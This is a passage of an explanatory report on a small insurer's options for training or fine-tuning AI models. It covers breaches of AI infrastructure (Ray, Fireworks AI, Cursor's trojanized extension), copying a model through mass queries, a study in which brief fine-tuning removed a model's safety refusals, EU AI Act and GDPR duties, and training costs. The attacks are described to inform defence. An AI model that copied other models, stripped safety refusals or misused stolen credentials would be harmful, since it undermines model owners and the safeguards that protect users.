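Ray is open-source software that spreads training and other heavy computing across many machines. Its control panel did not require a login by default, so anyone who could reach it over the internet could read commands, steal data and run code. In March 2024, the security firm Oligo reported that attackers were using this weakness to compromise AI workloads, according to SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform*.

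According to Ferra.ru's *Крупнейшая ИИ-платформа подверглась атаке*, the attackers tampered with models during training and got into internal networks and databases. They also reached accounts at services such as OpenAI, Hugging Face and Stripe, and installed cryptocurrency miners on the victims' machines. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that this was a vulnerability, arguing that Ray exists to run code remotely and that users should deploy it only inside a protected network.

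Both sides have a point, but Anyscale's answer depends on every builder having someone who knows how to protect the network. In November 2025 Oligo reported that a new campaign was targeting the same weakness and that more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet. Around the same time, Ray's developers added a login in version 2.52, but builders had to switch it on. An insurer that uses Ray should turn on the login and keep the panel off the public internet.

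### Breaking into the running system

Encrypting a model's weights protects them if someone steals the disk. But the server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an intruder with administrator rights can copy them then.

Microsoft (2026) investigated break-ins at three kinds of AI system: a LiteLLM gateway, a document-retrieval system called RAGFlow and a workflow program called Kestra. In all three, the attackers wanted credentials, lasting access and computing power they could turn into money. Microsoft did not list stealing model weights among their aims, but a stolen credential may give access to the storage that holds them.

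On shared platforms, one customer can also break into another's files. In 2024, researchers from the security company Wiz tested Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, which all run models for customers. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) describes how they uploaded malicious models and broke out of the *containers*, the software barriers between customers. They reached other customers' models, datasets and code on all three platforms. The platforms fixed the flaws, but Wiz's technology chief, Ami Luttwak, argued that containers are not a strong enough barrier in general.

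### The two breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI, a Californian company with more than 10,000 customers, runs open-weight models for other companies and lets them train models on its machines. Attackers breached the company twice in October 2026. News reports often mix up the two breaches, which began in different places.

| | First breach | Second breach |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Internal Fireworks credentials | A cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines |
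| Dates | Fireworks noticed it on 6 October | 23 October at the cloud company, 24 October at Fireworks |
| What the attackers reached | Keys and passwords, billing details, some datasets and incomplete models | Billing details, datasets and model weights |
| Known victim | Uber | Notion, most probably |
| Fireworks' public notice | 9 October, corrected later | 9 November |

Fireworks' first bulletin understated the October theft. It said that attackers had read *environment variables*, settings that often hold passwords and keys, from some customers' evaluation jobs, and that the company had found no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes the later correction, which added billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets, and incomplete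 models". "Incomplete" could mean checkpoints from unfinished training or files that the attackers copied only in part. A customer that relied on the first bulletin would have changed its keys but had no reason to worry about its training data.

A supplier's stolen credentials can give a thief access to the customer's own storage, as happened to Uber. ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach* reports on Uber's filing with Iowa's attorney general. Uber had set up a cloud storage area for the work of its supplier, Fireworks, and Uber's own security team oversaw it. The theft took place on 7 October, a day after Fireworks first noticed malicious activity, and Uber learned of the breach on 9 October. The theft did not trigger Uber's alarms because the thief used valid credentials.

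The thief took images of driving licences and the names, addresses, birth dates and licence numbers extracted from them. Whittaker identified the supplier as Fireworks in the TechCrunch report *Uber confirms hackers stole thousands of drivers’ license information in data breach*, and Uber then confirmed this. ITPro found at least 16,236 affected drivers in state filings, while the Russian business magazine Инк reported nearly 150,000.

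In the second breach, the attackers went from the cloud company to Fireworks' development machines and ran their own program there. Fireworks said this "led to additional customer data impact" (quoted in Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Fireworks detected the attack the same day. *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) lists model weights among the data affected. Bloomberg reported that the attackers had reached tens of thousands of files, some with customer data, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*.

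Notion, which makes note-taking and document-sharing software, ran open-weight models on Fireworks and also used it to classify chats for a feature that shows companies how their staff use AI. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* gives the timeline. Fireworks told Notion about the breach on 2 November, nine days after detecting it, and Notion at first believed that only synthetic test data were involved. Notion cut the connection the next morning and deleted its files from Fireworks. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the attackers might have real customer records, and two days later Notion knew which records.

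The records were chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Notion could not link most of the transcripts to a customer. They still contained whatever users had typed, which might include passwords. ITPro reports that Notion's data was stolen in the first breach. But according to TechCrunch's account, relayed in UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*, the attackers reached the chats through the cloud company and the development system, which fits only the second breach.

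### How Cursor's training records led to another attack

The programming assistant Cursor used Fireworks to train and run models, according to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to storage holding records of users' coding-agent sessions, which Cursor could use for training. Attackers got the key from Fireworks. Cursor did not say in its published account in which of the two breaches they got it.

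Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that the key gave the attackers read-only access to the storage area, which let them copy the records, mostly from 2025. Some of these contained working credentials that nobody had removed. The attackers used them to get into several of Cursor's business tools, where they found customer-support data and more credentials.

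On 29 October, attackers used a stolen credential to put a tampered copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in Cursor's extension marketplace. The copy was designed to give them lasting remote access to the computer of anyone who installed it. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it was available from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time. Cursor says that at most 5,000 users received it, and TecnoAndroid adds that programming errors probably stopped it from working on many Windows and Mac computers.

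Less than 0.01% of Cursor's customers had credentials in the copied records, but those credentials gave the attackers access to Cursor's internal tools. The insurer's claim files could also contain credentials, such as a garage's password for a repair portal in an old email. Before training, the insurer should search the files for passwords and keys as well as names and policy numbers.

### What the thieves were after

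Fireworks believes its attackers were criminals who wanted to sell access to language models. Criminals who steal a company's key can run models at its expense or sell the access to others, a practice known as *LLMjacking*. Greig cites incident responders at Google who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day.

*“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists nine platforms that disclosed similar incidents in October, and Wiz had counted 14 by early November. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that Wiz found no common flaw and too little evidence to blame one group.

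This motive makes theft more likely for a small builder. Someone looking for keys to expensive models could break into the platform where the insurer trains and take the claim files as well, even with no interest in the insurer's own model. Losing the files would do more lasting harm than losing the keys, which the insurer can cancel within minutes, because the files contain medical histories that claimants cannot change.

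### Copying a model by asking it questions

An attacker can copy much of a model's behaviour without breaking into any system. The attacker sends the model many questions, saves the answers and fine-tunes another model on the pairs. This is called *distillation*, and companies also use it legitimately to make small models from large ones they own. The copy has different weights and may behave differently on questions unlike those the attacker asked.

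In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying its Claude models in this way. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and cited IP addresses, details of the requests and information from other companies as evidence. The three companies did not immediately answer reporters' questions. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to US lawmakers the same month.

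Anthropic's figures show heavy use through false accounts, but a company that resells access to Claude could produce similar traffic. The claim that Claude was copied therefore depends on what the requests contained and who sent them. Anthropic did not release the logs for outsiders to check.

The evidence is weaker for OpenCode, a programming tool that stores its users' keys to several model providers. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) reports that attackers broke into it on 16 October and that OpenCode called the incident a large-scale distillation attack. Users reported unauthorised charges of hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000. These charges indicate heavy use of the keys but don't establish distillation, because ordinary resale of access would have produced the same charges.

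A leaked API key can also expose a private model to copying. In 2025 an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accidentally published a key on GitHub, a site for sharing code. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reports that the key gave access to at least 60 private and fine-tuned models, some of which appeared to have been trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla. The security firm GitGuardian warned the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April.

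For a model as specialised as the insurer's, 20,000 answers might be enough to make a useful copy, since the insurer tuned it on that many files. A handler limited to 100 questions a day would need 200 days to collect them. An attacker using a leaked key with no limit could collect them much faster. Wiz traced one stolen key that was used for about 800,000 calls in 30 hours, a rate that would produce 20,000 answers in about 45 minutes.

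### Which controls suit which builder

Keeping training separate from other work suits every builder because it costs little. The insurer can keep real claim files only on the training server and give developers invented claims everywhere else. Fireworks' second breach might have done less damage if its development machines had been unable to reach real customer data.

Credentials that expire after an hour or so suit any builder that gives a supplier or a program access to its files. Infobae reports that attackers tested the keys in Wiz's two traced cases within 30 minutes, but heavy use began only four days later in one case and seven in the other. Keys that expired within an hour would have prevented the heavy use, but they would help less against an intruder who can create new ones. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* reports that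 Fireworks tightened controls on creating credentials afterwards, evidently because it saw that danger.

Limits on outgoing traffic work best on a builder's own training server, which has little need to contact the internet during a run. The insurer can block every destination except a short approved list. Slowing the connection too would protect the full model for a few hours, but a thief could still copy out the claim files in 32 seconds. An approved list also fails if the thief uses an approved route, as seems to have happened to Uber.

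Hardware-protected computing, which uses the sealed processors described earlier, is useful to an organisation that trains on sensitive files in a rented data centre, if the cloud company offers it. It adds less protection for an insurer that keeps its servers in a locked room, and it does not protect against someone who logs in with a valid password.

Rate limits matter most to a builder that offers its model to the public. The limit should cover all accounts that appear to belong together, because an attacker with 24,000 accounts needs only a few hundred answers through each. The insurer can use a simple limit per handler, and should look into any account that is sending queries all night.

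### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and others for the research organisation RAND, defines security levels for model weights by the strongest attacker each level is likely to stop. RAND had in mind the companies that develop the most advanced models. The last column of the table applies the levels to the insurer.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation | Realistic for the insurer? |
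|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Several days and up to $1,000 | Yes |
| 2 | A professional working alone | Several weeks and up to $10,000 | Yes, with careful routine security |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten professionals, several months and up to $1 million | In part, with help from a good cloud company |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers on a standard operation | 100 people, a year and up to $10 million | No |
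| 5 | The same hackers on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion | No |

The insurer can accept the risk at levels 4 and 5, because no state is likely to spend $10 million stealing a model that writes claims letters. Level 3 is harder to dismiss, because Fireworks attributed its first breach to a well-known criminal group and any company can have a dishonest employee.

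Insiders are also the hardest threat for a small builder to protect against. A larger company can require two engineers to approve every export of weights or training files. The insurer has only one machine-learning engineer, so the second approval would have to come from a manager who may not understand what is being exported.

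## What do contracts and law require of the builder and the provider?

A training platform may be the only company able to stop thieves from copying the insurer's claim files from it, yet its contract may promise very little. If the files are stolen, the claimants will still hold the insurer responsible. The threat matrix shows who has to control each threat, but not what each party has promised to do or who pays if a control fails.

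People harmed by an AI system usually turn to the organisation they were dealing with. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for the chatbot's answers, and the passenger did not have to find out who had built the chatbot.

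### Responsible but not accountable

When an organisation uses a model it did not train, OWASP considers the supplier "responsible, but not accountable per se" for unwanted content in the training data, such as poisoned, confidential or copyrighted material. The supplier is responsible because it chose the data and nobody else can clean them. But it has to compensate the customer for harm caused by the data only if a contract or law requires it, so OWASP advises customers to check licences, warranties and contracts.

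Many open-weight models come under the Apache 2.0 licence, which offers the work "as is" and without warranties, so an insurer may find little to rely on in their licences. A paying customer of a hosted model can at least ask for a warranty that the provider had the right to use its training data.

If the provider won't explain how it screens its training data for poisoned examples, the insurer can accept the risk, mitigate it with controls such as the payment checks described earlier, or avoid it. Accepting it might be reasonable if a handler reads every letter, but a named manager should record the decision and the reason. Avoiding it means dropping the feature or finding a supplier that discloses more, if one exists.

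A supplier's answers may be wrong, so OWASP recommends regular audits of outside parties. A small insurer is unlikely to get permission to inspect a large provider's data centre and will probably have to rely on an independent auditor's report. The insurer should check that the report covers the fine-tuning service, because an audit of the provider's ordinary hosting may not include the machines that hold customers' training files.

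### What fine-tuning services leave to the customer

The *Shared Responsibility Model* from Nscale, a cloud company that hosts and fine-tunes models, assigns 17 controls for fine-tuning: six to the customer, eight to Nscale and three to both. The customer is responsible for the content and quality of the training data, access to the account, its own application, data retention and privacy, legal compliance, and the settings of the training job. Nscale says it cannot take responsibility for these decisions because it cannot see their substance.

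A customer that only uses a hosted model is responsible for six controls too, but these cover its prompts and the model's settings instead of the training data and the job's settings. An insurer that tunes a model on Nscale and then uses it there would be responsible for all eight controls.

Amazon divides the work somewhat differently. Most of the advice in AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* concerns settings that the customer has to choose.

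| Task | Nscale | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and checking training examples | Customer | Customer, who can use an AWS tool to look for sensitive data |
| Storing the training files | Nscale | Customer, in its own storage area on AWS |
| Deciding who has access | Customer | Customer, through roles and permissions |
| Encryption | Shared, for data in transit | AWS encrypts stored files by default, and the customer can use its own key |
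| Keeping the training job off the internet | Nscale secures its network | Customer sets up a private network |
| Storing the base model's weights | Nscale | AWS |
| Storing the tuned weights | Not listed separately | AWS, in storage that it controls |

AWS supplies the parts for a private network, but the insurer has to create a network without internet access, connect it to the storage area and give the training job permission to use it. If the insurer's engineer skips this, the control is not in place, even though AWS has not broken a promise.

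Nscale's table has no row for testing whether the tuned model is still safe. Earlier experiments showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and only the insurer knows what its assistant is supposed to refuse. The insurer should therefore treat these tests as its own job unless the contract assigns them to someone else.

Shared controls need the most attention in the contract. Nscale lists incident response and notification as shared, but the list gives no deadline. Fireworks took nine days to tell Notion about the October breach. The insurer should ask for a contract that sets a deadline in hours, names a contact and requires the provider to preserve logs. These terms should be in the contract itself because documentation describes how a service works, and the provider can usually rewrite it. Nscale refers customers to separate terms for the contractual rules.

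### Copyright indemnities

An *indemnity* is a promise to cover another party's losses, such as damages and legal costs. Several large providers promise to defend customers if someone claims that a model's output infringes copyright. Fine-tuning can reduce that protection, and the companies have written their exceptions in different ways:

- OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 covered claims about the data OpenAI had used for training. They excluded claims to the extent that these arose from somebody else's fine-tuning or from training data the customer had supplied.
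- Amazon's service terms have used a narrower exception, which applies if the infringement would not have occurred without the customer's fine-tuning.
- Microsoft extended its Customer Copyright Commitment to its hosted OpenAI models in late 2023. It required customers to have sufficient rights to any data they used to customise the model, and to use certain safeguards.

Providers revise these terms often, so the insurer has to read the version in its own contract. None of the three versions protected a customer whose own training data caused the infringement. That seems fair, since the provider did not choose those data and may never have looked at them.

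Liability is hard to assign when nobody knows where a passage came from. Suppose the tuned assistant puts two paragraphs from a medical textbook into a letter, and the publisher sues. If the paragraphs came from the provider's pre-training data, the insurer would want the provider to pay. The provider could answer that the base model never produced them. The insurer could check by giving the base model the same prompt. If it writes the same paragraphs, fine-tuning probably didn't cause the problem. If it doesn't, the insurer can search its claim files for them. The insurer should keep the base model's test results, because a host may have retired that model by the time the publisher complains.

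An insurer that downloads an open-weight model under a free licence normally gets no indemnity. It could buy one by using the same model through a cloud company that offers indemnities, but it would then be sending its claims to a host again.

### When fine-tuning makes a builder the model's legal provider

Under the EU's AI Act, the legal provider of a general-purpose AI model is the organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Legal providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties might deter an insurer from fine-tuning a model if they applied after every fine-tuning run.

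The Act leaves open how much an organisation can change a model before it becomes the legal provider of the result. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July 2025, fill the gap. An organisation that modifies a model becomes its legal provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, its potential to cause harm on a large scale). As an indication of such a change, the Commission uses this test:

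compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

The insurer's 8-billion-parameter base model took 7.2×10^23 FLOP to pre-train, according to the compute rule given earlier. The threshold is therefore:

7.2×10^23 ÷ 3 = 2.4×10^23 FLOP

One training pass over the claim files takes 4.8×10^17 FLOP, so the threshold is 500,000 times as high. The insurer would need about 5 trillion tokens of training text to reach it, or 10 billion claim files of the current length.

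If a builder does not know how much compute went into the original model and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of a fixed amount. For a model with systemic risk, the fixed amount is 10^25 FLOP, which gives a threshold of about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. For any other general-purpose model it is 10^23 FLOP, which gives about 3.3×10^22 FLOP. The lower threshold is still around 70,000 times the compute used in the insurer's single pass. But it is only about a seventh of the threshold that the insurer calculated from the model's real size, so a builder planning a very large run has a reason to find out how much compute went into its base model.

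The test appears to still apply after the 2026 changes to the AI Act. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same one-third threshold and says that modifiers become legal providers only in exceptional circumstances. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary from July, also gives 10^23 FLOP as the current indicative threshold for a general-purpose model, and 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can enforce these rules, including with fines.

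An organisation that crosses the threshold has to document only its own modification, and its copyright policy and public summary of training data need to cover only the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the builder must notify the Commission and assess those risks. The original developer may also keep its own duties, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

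When a customer fine-tunes a model through a provider's interface, the Commission would decide case by case whether the customer or the provider had modified it, with control of the weights as an important factor. An insurer that tunes on a platform and never receives the weights can therefore argue that it is not the modifier. But if an insurer hires a contractor to develop a model on its behalf and then places that model on the market, the insurer is the legal provider.

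Pre-training from scratch would bring the insurer under these rules almost at once. Training its 8-billion-parameter model would take more than the indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP, and the model could write text on any subject. Keeping the model in-house might not exempt the insurer, because the Commission also counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a service or affect people's rights. Deciding claims would probably meet both descriptions.

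### Does compute measure the right thing?

Compute is easy to calculate and hard to dispute. The Commission also chose a relative threshold so that builders would not be penalised for choosing a small model. Training on the same data takes more compute with a large model than with a small one, so the threshold rises with the original model's compute.

However, a small amount of training can change a model a great deal. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the law firm DLA Piper's blog Technology's Legal Edge, says that a modification above the threshold will generally be presumed to be a significant change. It objects that fine-tuning on modest amounts of data has already changed models' capabilities quickly.

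The experiments on lost refusals support this criticism. Guo and colleagues made Llama-3.1-8B much less safe by fine-tuning it on only 100 everyday examples. If each example had 500 tokens, their five passes over the data used about 1.2×10^16 FLOP. The legal threshold for that model would be about 20 million times higher.

The criticism is strong if the threshold is meant to find every dangerous modification, but weaker if it is meant only to decide who writes the documents that accompany a general-purpose model, because a model that has lost its refusals may have learned nothing new. The Commission admits that few modifications are likely to meet the criterion now, and it may change its approach as technology and the market evolve. The insurer is far below the threshold, but that is not evidence that its model is safe.

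### High-risk systems have a separate rule

The AI Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is the finished product that uses the model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* gives the example of a company that modestly fine-tunes a model and offers a system based on it under its own brand. The company becomes the legal provider of the system, but not of the model. If the system is high-risk, the company has heavy duties that do not depend on compute.

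The insurer's motor claims assistant is probably not high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing risk and setting prices for people who want life or health insurance, but not handling motor claims. The insurer could make the assistant high-risk without training anything, for example by using it to suggest health insurance premiums.

An organisation that builds its own high-risk system is its legal provider from the start. Article 25 deals with systems that somebody else has already put on the market or into service. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, sets out three ways in which a customer can become the legal provider:

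- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk afterwards.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

A short fine-tuning run could count as a substantial modification if the original provider had not planned for it and it affected the system's compliance with the Act. It is not yet clear which runs would qualify. The Commission was preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to a list of forthcoming guidance on IPEX, a website where the EU's parliaments exchange documents.

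When a customer takes over as legal provider, the original company loses that status for the system but still has to help. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) now defines this help as sufficient technical documents, information about known limitations and failures, and targeted access for testing. The original company owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. An insurer that ignored that restriction would have all the duties of a legal provider but no right to the documents it needed to fulfil them.

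The legal provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with whoever supplies its model, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. A small insurer probably could not negotiate such an agreement with a company whose weights it had downloaded. Developers that release a general-purpose model under a genuinely free and open-source licence also do not have to prepare the usual documentation for companies that build on it, unless the model has systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, which the insurer can read.

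The 2026 amendments postponed these duties. According to Mayer Brown, the rules for high-risk uses such as employment and education apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Health insurance pricing is in the first group. Systems in use before the relevant date fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An insurer that retrains a pricing model monthly would have to consider whether an update had ended its exemption.

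A customer that uses a high-risk system unchanged also has duties. Under Osborne Clarke's text, it must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The insurer should therefore make sure that its host's settings don't delete those logs sooner.

### Personal data in the training set

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the insurer is the *controller* of its claim files because it decides why and how to use them. A training platform is normally a *processor*, which acts on the insurer's instructions under a written contract. If the platform has a data breach, it must tell the insurer without undue delay. The insurer then normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator. If both companies are responsible for the same damage, a claimant can recover the full amount from either,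 and the companies can then divide the cost between themselves.

A trained model may itself count as personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a large language model does not store personal data, since its weights hold fragments of language and not records about people. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, took a stricter view that December in its Opinion 28/2024. It considers a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set, and an insignificant risk that a user could obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Regulators have to consider every means that someone is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

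The insurer is unlikely to pass this test if it trains on unedited files, because a fine-tuned model can reveal details repeated in them. But the Board considers context, so a model that only employees can use may be easier to defend than a public chatbot. The insurer's own extraction tests would be useful evidence if it keeps the results.

The insurer also needs a legal basis for training. The Opinion discusses *legitimate interest* most, which has three parts. Wanting to answer claims faster is probably a legitimate interest. The second part, necessity, is harder to meet because the insurer must show that no less intrusive method would achieve the same goal. If the model could learn the house style equally well from letters with names and policy numbers removed, training on the originals is not necessary. Finally, the claimants' interests must not outweigh the insurer's, and claimants may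 not expect a letter about a car accident to be used to train a model.

Health data need a further justification, which the Board did not examine in Opinion 28/2024. The GDPR lets an insurer use a medical report when this is necessary to handle a legal claim, but training a general assistant on that report years later is a different purpose. Some national laws have special rules for insurance. Unless one of these rules clearly applies, the insurer would be safer removing medical details or asking for explicit consent.

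Article 4a, added to the European Union's AI Act by the 2026 amendments, exceptionally allows builders and users of AI to process health data and other sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The insurer might use this permission to check whether its assistant offers disabled claimants less money. It would have to show that invented or anonymised data would not be adequate, restrict and record access, and delete the data once it had corrected the bias. It also could not pass the data to other parties, which may rule out running the check on a hosted platform. The article does not permit training on medical reports to improve the assistant's letters.

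In November 2025 the Commission proposed separate, broader amendments to the GDPR that would confirm legitimate interest as a possible legal basis for developing AI and allow some leftover sensitive data in training sets, subject to safeguards. The insurer cannot rely on these amendments unless they become law.

If a builder trains a model unlawfully, regulators can fine it, restrict the model's use or order it to delete data. The Board says regulators may also order it to delete the model. An insurer with an adapter could comply and train a replacement on cleaned files within a few hours. An organisation that had pre-trained its own model would lose the whole pre-training run.

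The Board also expects an organisation that deploys somebody else's model to make an appropriate check of whether the developer trained it lawfully. The check might cover where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a violation. This expectation applies to the insurer even though it took no part in training the base model.

Claimants can ask the insurer to erase their data, and the insurer normally has one month to respond, with up to two more for complex requests. If a request covers what the model has learned, monthly retraining leaves almost no margin when the request arrives just after a run. The insurer could retrain more often or, more simply, leave names out of the training set.

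### Copyright in the training data

An organisation that collects training data copies it, and needs permission or a legal exception to do so. A customer that uses a hosted model unchanged doesn't make these copies, but it may still face a claim over the model's output.

EU law allows copying for text and data mining if the builder has lawful access to the work and the owner has not reserved the right. Online publishers can make that reservation in machine-readable form. The Commission expects anyone who legally counts as a provider of a general-purpose model, including an open-source one, to identify and comply with these reservations. A builder that pre-trains on billions of web pages therefore needs software that checks for reservations and applies them before the pages enter its collection.

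The insurer's own files are less risky, but other people may have rights in them. A doctor may own the copyright in a report, a garage in its photographs and a claimant in a long letter of complaint. Few of them are likely to sue over an internal assistant. Bought material needs more care. A subscription to a legal database usually lets employees read the articles, but the licence may forbid using them to train a model. Ross Intelligence used legal summaries from the publisher Thomson Reuters to train a competing research tool. A US court rejected its fair-use defence in February 2025, and Ross appealed.

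The source of the copies can matter as much as the training. In June 2025 a US judge found that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The insurer should record where it obtained every outside document and under what licence. It can use the same provenance records that help it trace poisoned files.

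Courts have disagreed about whether a model's weights can contain an illegal copy. In November 2025 a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that this was a form of reproduction. A week earlier, the High Court in London had found that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its weights did not store the photographs used to train it. The two courts considered different models under different laws, and higher courts may rule differently.

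A builder has more reason than a hosted customer to follow these cases. If weights can contain a copy of a song, an insurer that downloads them may be copying the song onto its own server, even if its assistant only writes claims letters.

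## Why do few organisations train their own models, and is that changing?

In August 2025 OWASP wrote that organisations did not often train or fine-tune generative models themselves, "given the high cost and required expertise". The current web version of OWASP's guide says that training often costs millions of dollars, and that few organisations fine-tune because of "the cost of compute and the complexity involved". The figures support the claim about training. For fine-tuning, they support complexity as a reason but not the cost of compute, which is now one of the smallest costs of a modest project.

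### What the computing costs

The compute rule gave 7.2×10^23 FLOP for pre-training a model with 8 billion parameters and 4.8×10^17 FLOP for one pass over the insurer's claim files. Suppose a current chip does 4×10^14 useful operations a second, twice the speed assumed for the single processor earlier:

7.2×10^23 ÷ (4×10^14) = 1.8×10^9 seconds = 500,000 chip-hours

4.8×10^17 ÷ (4×10^14) = 1,200 seconds = 20 minutes

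A recent project gives a price for those hours. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe a model that the legal and news publisher Thomson Reuters built on top of an existing open-weight one. They estimate the chip costs of the final run at under $450,000 for three weeks, and they never had more than 368 of Nvidia's B200 chips. If all 368 ran without a break, the price was:

$450,000 ÷ (368 × 21 × 24 hours) ≈ $2.43 per chip-hour

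The real rate was higher if some of the chips were idle or used for other work, and a small customer might pay more than a large one.

| Run | Chip-hours | Cost at $2.43 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the 8-billion-parameter model | 500,000 | $1.2 million |
| One pass over the claim files | One third | $0.81 |
| Three passes over the claim files | 1 | $2.43 |

Real pre-training runs can take many more chip-hours than this estimate. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, the same amount as in the example, and reported using 1.46 million chip-hours on an older type of chip. At $2.43 per chip-hour, that would cost about $3.5 million.

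A builder also pays for runs it throws away. It first has to test data mixtures and learning rates on small models, and a choice that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Sometimes the model stops improving after a week, and the engineers have to go back to an earlier checkpoint or start again. If the insurer spent as much on experiments as on the final run and lost one run halfway through, its bill would rise from $1.2 million to $3 million. OWASP's "millions of dollars" is therefore about right even for a small model, without counting the cost of collecting and cleaning 15 trillion tokens of text.

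### BloombergGPT

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model it had trained from scratch on a roughly equal mix of financial and general text. The final training run took 53 days on 512 chips and used about half of Bloomberg's budget of 1.3 million chip-hours. The team had abandoned earlier attempts when the model stopped improving.

BloombergGPT did better on financial tasks than open models of similar size. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before Bloomberg published its paper. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and others compared the two models on public tests of financial language, and GPT-4, a general-purpose model, did better on most of them.

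The comparison shows how quickly a specialist model can lose its lead. Providers kept paying to improve their general models, while Bloomberg would have had to pay for another long training run to keep up. The comparison left out Bloomberg's private tasks, so the model may still have been useful to the company.

A builder that starts from an open-weight model can instead benefit from other companies' progress, and most of the recent projects start this way. In *What I learned from companies training their own models*, Lorica (2026) describes work at Thomson Reuters, Cursor, C3 AI, ByteDance, Cisco and Reddit, and finds that such teams generally do not pre-train a general model from scratch. Several of them use *continued pre-training*, which means training an existing model on large amounts of text from one field before teaching it particular tasks. This costs more than the insurer's short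 run but far less than pre-training from scratch.

### What fine-tuning costs besides computing

The final training run accounted for about 1% of Thomson Reuters' spending on its model. Chen and colleagues estimate that the whole development cost about $40 million, including staff, experts, suppliers and computing, and say most of this went on research, engineering and experiments the company can reuse. The technical team had at most three dozen people. According to Lorica, the company could also draw on more than 3,000 legal and tax experts, decades of curated material, and tests that could detect when a model improved at law but got worse at something else.

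The insurer's project would be tiny by comparison, but its costs would follow a similar pattern. Someone has to check the training data, and reading each of the 20,000 letters once, at three minutes a letter, would take handlers 1,000 hours. At an assumed $40 an hour, that is $40,000, or about 50,000 times what the chip time for one pass costs. The insurer could have handlers read a sample and software check the rest, but would then miss more of the poisoned or careless letters.

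Data preparation can need a lot of computing too. The telephone company AT&T trained OTel 2.0, a model for running telecom networks, on top of Google's open-weight Gemma 4. Red Hat, a software supplier to the project, says AT&T used about 530 chips just to prepare the data, processing more than 1 trillion tokens to produce roughly 440 billion for training. Other models generated much of this text. According to Microsoft's *First-of-its-kind telecom AI deployment*, using open models for this instead of the leading closed ones saved tens of millions of dollars. Microsoft sold AT&T the service, so it has a commercial interest in that estimate.

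The training itself was probably much cheaper. Microsoft gives a slightly lower figure of about 400 billion training tokens, and OTel 2.0 has 31 billion parameters:

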